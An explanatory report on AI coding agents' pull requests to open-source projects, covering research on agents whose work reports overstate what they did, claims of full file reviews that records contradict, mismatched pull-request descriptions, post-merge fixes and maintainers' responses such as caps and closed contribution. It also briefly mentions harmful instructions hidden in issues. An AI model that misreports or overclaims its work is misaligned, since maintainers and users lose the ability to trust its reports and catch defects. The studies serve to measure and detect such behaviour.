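*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) had agents build a Python library from its specification with nobody to answer questions. It separates early terminations, in which the agent declared the task finished in fewer than 100 turns, from non-finishes, in which the agent halted to wait for the user or reached a system timeout without ever declaring the task finished.

Qwen3-Thinking terminated early in 49.0% of tasks and GPT-5 in 13.4%. But GPT-5 failed to finish 84.5% of tasks, often because it paused to ask whether it should continue. Claude Sonnet 4 never terminated early and failed to finish only 1.9%, but the libraries it wrote passed 37% of the tests on average.

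The 100-turn limit is arbitrary, since a quick, correct run would also count as early. All these models date from 2025, and the GPT-5.6 models did not do this on ImpasseBench, where they either finished or asked for help. The distinction still applies to pull requests, because if an agent stops to ask "I have set up the structure, should I proceed?" and nobody answers, the pull request will look abandoned.

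### When an agent's own record contradicts its report

A wrong report is more serious if the agent's own record shows that it is unsupported. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents. They compared each claim with the commands, results and files recorded up to that point, and called it unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could establish. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%).

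To classify such claims, the researchers collected 339 others that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others misreported a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or stated an unproven cause as fact. The true mix may differ because the collection omits false claims that no user noticed.

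Agents that overstate what they have finished have often done real work. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request from a contributor's fork, the contributor's own copy of the repository. It merged the changes, got 225 tests to pass, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the fork, so the pull request had not changed. The user noticed only because GitHub still displayed the old conflicts. In another case, an agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

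Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' claims about whether they had read the files they were asked to review, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Twelve models worked on up to five reviews each, such as a security audit of a billing service, and had to report how they had chosen what to read. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

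Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of those runs they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 28% they did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the reader least often, in 59% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna most often, in 96%. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

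These rates are probably higher than those in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the reviews mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The finding still matters for pull requests, because a maintainer may rely on a sentence such as "I checked every function that calls `parse_date`".

An agent's admission that something is missing seems much more reliable than its claim that the work is complete. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The researchers found that the record contradicted nine of the final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted a gap or a failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run.

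Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because a grader can't always tell whether the agent did the work. They did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

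Automatic checking looks more promising. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the session record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. But the detector needs the full session record, which a maintainer usually doesn't have for an outsider's pull request.

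### Descriptions that do not match the code

Without the session record, a maintainer can still compare the description with the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this automatically for 23,247 closed pull requests in AIDev. Their score combines three values between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

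The first value measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, the second whether the pull request changes the types of file the description mentions, and the third whether the wording suits the type of task. Any score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. If the description mentions new tests but the pull request changes no test files, the second value may be 0, which limits the score to 0.6 and makes it a serious mismatch. If only the length or task value is 0, the pull request can still score up to 0.7 and pass.

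By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin. When Gong and colleagues checked the score against 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand, 74% of the pull requests it flagged did have a mismatch, and it found 55% of all the mismatches. If those rates held for the whole set of pull requests, the true share would be about 2.4%.

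The researchers also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45%, the description claimed changes that were not in the code. In 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 19% it was only a placeholder or generic text.

In 74% of Copilot's mismatches, the description claimed changes that were missing from the code. Many of these were probably unfinished work rather than false reports. Copilot opens a draft pull request before it writes the code, so if a session fails or someone cancels it, the pull request can be left with a description of the planned change and an empty diff. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". People merged only 8 of Copilot's 234 mismatched pull requests, so few of them seem to have misled anyone.

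Across all agents, people merged 28% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch between description and code, and 80% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size of the change. A misleading description may lead reviewers to reject a pull request, but an unfinished change can cause both the mismatch and the rejection.

This 1.7% differs from Yang and colleagues' 37% mostly because the two studies could detect different problems. Suppose the date-parser agent writes "Both functions now use `split_date`", but has changed only `parse_date`. The description would pass Gong and colleagues' check because it has a suitable length, mentions the right type of file and suits the task. Yang and colleagues would compare the sentence with the code and count it as unfaithful.

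### Fixes after the merge

Some unfinished work gets through review and has to be corrected in a later pull request. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. It looked for later bug fixes that merged in the same project within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each fix repaired the earlier change. A person checked a sample of the fixes that the model identified as repairs and found that about 90% were identified correctly.

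The comparison with human work uses only the period that both datasets cover, in which 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.7%) needed a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%). The odds ratio of 1.62 mentioned earlier compares agents and people within the same repositories, and its 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39. It is fairly clear that agent pull requests needed fixes more often, but how much more often is uncertain, and the absolute difference is only about 1.4 percentage points. The method misses slower fixes and those in other files, so the true rates are probably higher for both groups.

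Agent pull requests with more commits before the merge were more likely to need a fix later. Among those in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix. In the pooled data, pull requests that later needed a fix had also received slightly less review.

Fixes usually came from the same kind of author as the pull request. Of the 263 fixes to agent pull requests, 69.6% came from the agent that wrote the pull request, 27.4% from people, and 3% from other agents or bots. Copilot made 95% of the fixes to its own pull requests, and Codex made 59%. People made 89% of the fixes to human pull requests.

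The 69.6% shows which tool wrote the repair but not who noticed the fault, so it is not evidence that agents come back to finish their work. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, and not the session that wrote the original code. A person or an automatic rule had to start the agent again with a new task. Most repositories in Russo's study also had pull requests from only one agent, so a team that gives its bugs to an agent will usually give them to the one that wrote the code.

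## What these failures cost maintainers and how projects have responded

Suppose five strangers see the date-parser issue and each spends two minutes asking a coding agent to fix it. All five pull requests arrive within a week. If a maintainer takes 20 minutes to review each one, the project spends 100 minutes on review and can merge only one of them. Far fewer people would have tried if they had to write the code by hand.

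An agent can produce a change that looks finished in minutes, but a maintainer still needs about as long as before to check whether it is right and whether the project wants it. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. These totals include work inside companies, so they don't show how much the load on volunteers has grown.

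### What reviewers say about the cost

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with code review experience. The researchers emailed reviewers from projects that receive agent pull requests and developers from 182 other active projects, and advertised on LinkedIn. About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

Among respondents, 78% had seen the number of pull requests needing review rise since AI pull requests became common in their projects, and 58% called the rise moderate or significant. Some 26% considered low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a major problem, and another 35% considered them a minor one.

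Most respondents did not object to AI-written code as such. They put off pull requests that left them with work the contributor should have done:

| Reason for putting off or skipping an AI-authored pull request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 65% |
| Very large change with no clear breakdown | 51% |
| Changed behaviour without tests | 51% |
| Unfamiliar code without an explanation | 46% |
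| Failing CI that nobody has tried to fix | 40% |
| Contributor has not answered earlier review comments | 34% |

The researchers call this leftover work "reviewability debt", and even a correct change can create it. For example, if an agent correctly fixes a date parser but doesn't explain in the description why existing results stay the same, the maintainer has to work that out from the code.

Newcomers could earn a review through their conduct. In rating what makes a newcomer's AI-authored pull request credible, 82% of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to the first comments, 81% to evidence of testing, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. Some reviewers had also become blunter and taught less. One objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

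The survey measured opinions rather than time spent, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured review times at one company that had told its developers to double their output. AI-authored pull requests there took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the merge. The share of all pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Merge and revert rates stayed stable, but the stable merge rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because review had become easier to pass.

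*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) analysed more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used open-source projects. After 2025, the number of pull requests rose and the share merged fell, most sharply for people who contributed only once. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* estimates that the merge rate for that group was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. This may be because submissions got worse or because reviewers became less patient.

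### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-value material that people generate quickly and in bulk. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (published in November 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or a label. A manual check removed 173 false matches, leaving 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

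The monthly number stayed very low until autumn 2025, then rose to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, the highest in the data. It was still 335 in July, the last month covered, so it may have peaked later. Two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the command-line toolkit Click, account for 42% of the total.

The search misses bad pull requests that maintainers closed without calling them slop, so the true number is surely higher. But part of the increase may come from more maintainers using the word.

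Most of these pull requests look ordinary. The median one has a single commit and changes 37 lines in two files, and two thirds link to an issue. Contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of them, or 15.5% including those who admitted it only when a maintainer asked. Maintainers merged only 11 of the pull requests. Those closed without merging stayed open for 3.25 days on average, but half were closed within about six hours.

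The researchers also recorded the reasons maintainers and bots gave. The table lists the most common ones, and a pull request can have several.

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 0 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
| Had no value for the project | 92 | 0 |
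| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Contributor's profile looked suspicious | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | 0 |
| Lacked evidence of checking | 67 | 10 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 0 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, most of the pull requests had no stated reason, but this was true of only 439 of the 1,779 that the researchers could still read, or about a quarter. Of those 439, 339 came from Transformers and Click.

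Maintainers named a failed fix or a failed build in at most 106 cases. They complained far more often that a change made no sense, had no value or broke a rule. The quick closures suggest that maintainers spend little time on a slop pull request once they have recognised it. They probably spend more time recognising it, and reviewing changes that look good enough to deserve a full review.

### The risk of accusing the wrong person

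A maintainer who closes a pull request only because it looks AI-generated may be rejecting code that the contributor wrote without AI. The slop study has no independent evidence of who or what wrote the code, and its researchers accept that maintainers may sometimes have flagged the work of inexperienced people. They find the low rate of protest, 4.1%, somewhat reassuring, but newcomers may leave without protesting if a stranger calls their first contribution slop.

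The chance that a maintainer wrongly accuses a contributor of submitting slop depends on the share of the project's pull requests that are slop. Suppose a maintainer recognises 80% of slop by its appearance and mistakes 5% of other pull requests for slop. If 50 of 100 pull requests are slop, the maintainer flags 40 of them correctly and about 2.5 others wrongly, so 6% of the accusations are false. If only 10 are slop, the maintainer flags 8 correctly and 4.5 others wrongly, so 36% are false. A maintainer who learned to spot slop on a project that receives a lot of it will therefore make a much larger share of false accusations on a project where it is rare.

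Maintainers can avoid most of this risk by naming a fault that anyone can check, such as a missing test, without raising the question of who or what wrote the code. It also helps to let contributors appeal. The browser extension Refined GitHub, for example, has a bot that closes pull requests that look AI-generated but invites people who have tested their change to add a screenshot or video.

### Limiting who can open a pull request

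Projects have tried several ways to reduce the load. These deal with different failures, and each gives somebody extra work.

| Response | What it reduces | What it leaves | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each outsider's open pull requests | Floods from one person | Many people who each send one bad change | Outsiders with several good changes |
| No outside code | Unwanted changes, broken rules and abandoned work from outsiders | Mistakes by the maintainers' own agents | Maintainers, who must produce every fix, and users whose needs are not a priority |
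| The project's own agents | Guesses by agents that lack project knowledge | Wrong fixes that convince both the agents and the maintainer | Maintainers, who build, pay for and check the agents |
| Automated review | Bugs visible in the code | Changes that work but that nobody wants | Contributors, who answer the comments, and maintainers, who still decide |

Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from people with write access (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it introduced a cap on how many pull requests someone without write access can have open in a project at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Anyone who reaches the limit has to close a pull request, or wait for one to be merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people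 they trust. A pull request that an agent opens counts towards its operator's limit.

GitHub quotes maintainers who like the cap. An AutoGPT maintainer says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again, and a Homebrew maintainer says the project can now cope with the volume from enthusiastic users. GitHub gives no figures for review time, merge rates or lost contributions.

The slop study suggests that capping each person's open pull requests will miss much of the problem. Its 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, and the median person sent one. In Click, 256 people sent the 291 flagged pull requests, so even a limit of one at a time would have stopped few of them. GitHub is exploring controls for people who send changes to hundreds of projects at once.

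### Projects that refuse outside code

The maintainers of the drawing library tldraw announced in January 2026 that they would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!*, tldraw's founder, Ruiz (2026), describes changes that passed the tests but ignored existing patterns, and large pull requests whose authors never signed the required contributor agreement.

Some of the strangest changes began with Ruiz's own AI tool. He had written a command that told Claude Code to turn a hasty note into a detailed issue, and it sometimes invented a bug. Outsiders then gave the issue to their agents, which "fixed" the bug. Before he used the command, his notes were visibly hasty, so nobody put much work into them. An agent could have discovered that the bug did not exist by trying to reproduce it, but the project had also published a false report that looked carefully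 researched.

Ruiz doesn't object to AI-written code and expects his own team to use AI tools. If code is easy to write, he asks, "why would I want someone else to write it?" He still wants outsiders to report problems and discuss designs.

*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) uses the term "stewardship community" for projects in which a small core group writes the code while others contribute reports and ideas. It describes five such projects whose maintainers use agents themselves. OpenAI's Codex project accepts outside code only by invitation, and the web browser Ladybird doesn't accept it at all. Ghostty, a terminal program, lets newcomers submit code once a maintainer has vouched for them.

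Other projects have restricted outside pull requests for different reasons. The document-signing project Documenso cites attacks on the software supply chain in *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026). The note-taking app Joplin lacks reviewers and closes new contributors' pull requests without reading them, according to *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*.

In a project closed to outside code, the maintainers who run the agents can tell them things that nobody has written down. But outsiders can no longer advance an unpopular request by writing the code themselves, so they have to wait until a maintainer considers it worth the time.

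### Maintainers who put agents on their own side

Some maintainers are pleased with what agents now send them. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI is involved in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the project hid symptoms and were not worth merging. He writes that AI fixes have improved over the past year and are now "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Users who once sent only a bug report now often send a detailed pull request, and he values even an imperfect one because it shows that somebody ran into a real problem.

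De Icaza also describes the "Promptsplainer", a contributor who gets a confident explanation from a chatbot and trusts it over the maintainer's experience. When the maintainer points out a flaw, the contributor pastes the comment into the chatbot and sends back whatever it produces. The maintainer is in effect reviewing an agent's work through a person who adds no understanding. De Icaza says that even an occasional encounter can be infuriating.

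Before reading a patch line by line, he runs review tools from both Claude and ChatGPT. He reports that they find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He can then tell the contributor what to fix, or finish an important change himself if the contributor disappears. He pays for the reviews himself. His account covers one library and gives no error rates.

de Icaza has been on the other side too. He offered a small, tested fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed his use of AI, and the project rejected it under its AI policy. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements and now finds it easier to keep them in its own copy.

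Vercel, a hosting company, automated much more of the work on AI SDK, its open-source library for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes a set of agents with one task each, such as reproducing a bug or reviewing a fix. Each agent works in an isolated environment because a stranger could hide harmful instructions in an issue. A person reviews and merges every change.

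In July, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from a web search. One agent classified the request. A second wrote a small program to confirm that the feature was missing, then wrote a specification. A third wrote the code and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and a fourth reviewed the change. Grammel then read the evidence and the code, and merged the change.

After four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests the project merged each week. Open issues had fallen 17%, from 1,022 to 844. Grammel and Dodds do not report how many hours the maintainers saved or how often the agents' changes needed later fixes. Vercel also sells the services the system runs on.

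Vercel's team can learn over time what its own agents do well, but it can't do this with a stranger's agents. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) quotes Grammel on developing trust in a "particular agent configuration" that has repeatedly fixed the same kind of bug.

### Agents reviewing agents

AI tools already review many of the pull requests that agents write. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent pull requests, mostly from 2025, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 208,145 of these, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. A product may overlook the same mistake in both roles, although the study did not test this. The study also can't show whether a person reviewed the change.

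Automated review may add to maintainers' work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer after its release in February 2025. The number of pull requests and the review workload rose sharply at first. Human submissions later declined, but the increase in bot submissions lasted. Pull requests from humans merged faster than before, while those from bots merged more slowly.

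One likely reason is that instant feedback encourages people to submit more, while a person still makes the final decision. But the results for bots are weak evidence about coding agents, because most of the bots followed fixed rules, for example to update dependencies, and accounts run by AI agents produced only 1.7% of the pull requests. Projects also chose whether to adopt the reviewer, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

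### Proposals to divide the pull request

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) distinguishes five of the jobs a pull request does at once and reviews 50 documents, such as product announcements and project policies, to see what people suggest for each.

| Role of the pull request | What people propose |
|---|---|
| Integration: combining and merging changes | Merge directly from a conversation with an agent |
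| Review: inspecting and discussing changes | Review in that conversation, review the prompt as well as or instead of the code, or sort changes by risk |
| Recording reasons | Save the agent's prompts and actions with each commit |
| Accountability: who proposed and approved a change | Give agents their own identities and permissions, or require someone to vouch for contributors |
| Outside contribution | Let outsiders submit a prompt that the maintainers run |

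Eleven of the documents propose replacing the pull request altogether, but only Zed, a company that makes a code editor, reported doing so. Its tool Delta lets developers write, review and merge changes inside conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta this way. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor because it doesn't want to strand outside contributors.

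Session records might have helped the date-parser maintainer, who could have read that the agent considered `day_first` and rejected it. But full records are long and may contain passwords or private data, and Treude and Baltes found no test of whether session records help reviewers find defects. Nearly half of the 50 documents came from companies that sell related products. Projects had most often responded by restricting contributions.

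Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose a way for outsiders to contribute knowledge instead of code. An outsider would still explore the problem with an agent, but would submit a checked summary of what they learned, along with the tests and failed attempts. If the maintainers accepted the idea, their own agent would write the code under the project's rules. The European user could submit examples of misread dates and an argument for `day_first`, and the maintainers could reject the idea before anyone reviewed an implementation.

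This method would address missing project knowledge and broken rules, but it adds several steps. Zhang and Sun expect it to be too slow for small fixes, and have tried it only in a simulation based on seven merged pull requests. An outsider's summary could also be polished but wrong, like Ruiz's AI-written issues.

### Newcomers and review time

A project that refuses outside code probably loses little code at first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites earlier research in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. The larger loss may come years later, because review is also how newcomers learn a project and how maintainers find their successors. Robles and German warn that a small team with good agents can stay productive while nobody is learning to replace it. Vouching still lets newcomers contribute, but maintainers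 may mostly vouch for people like themselves.

Suppose a project gains one long-term contributor for every 500 pull requests from newcomers, each pull request takes 20 minutes to review, and the new contributor then works four hours a week. The project spends about 167 hours on review, and the contributor's work makes up for that time in about 42 weeks. If 1,000 slop pull requests arrive as well, making up the time takes about 63 weeks if maintainers can dismiss each one in five minutes, or 125 weeks if each needs a full 20-minute review.

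Under these assumptions, staying open is worthwhile if contributors usually remain for several years or if maintainers can recognise slop quickly. A project whose contributors tend to leave within a year would save time by closing. The calculation leaves out the help that newcomers give each other and the strain on maintainers, both of which could change the result.

Newcomers may have been losing opportunities before the surge in slop. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) examined 37 popular projects and found that the share of issues labelled for beginners began to fall in January 2024. Slop pull requests became common only in late 2025, so they can't have started the decline.

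Nobody has yet measured what happens to newcomers after a project restricts pull requests. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that added restrictions with similar ones that did not. Some projects are trying to stay open to newcomers without reviewing strangers' code. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and reposts its content as an issue or a discussion. Its maintainers then look for ways to bring the contributor into the project.
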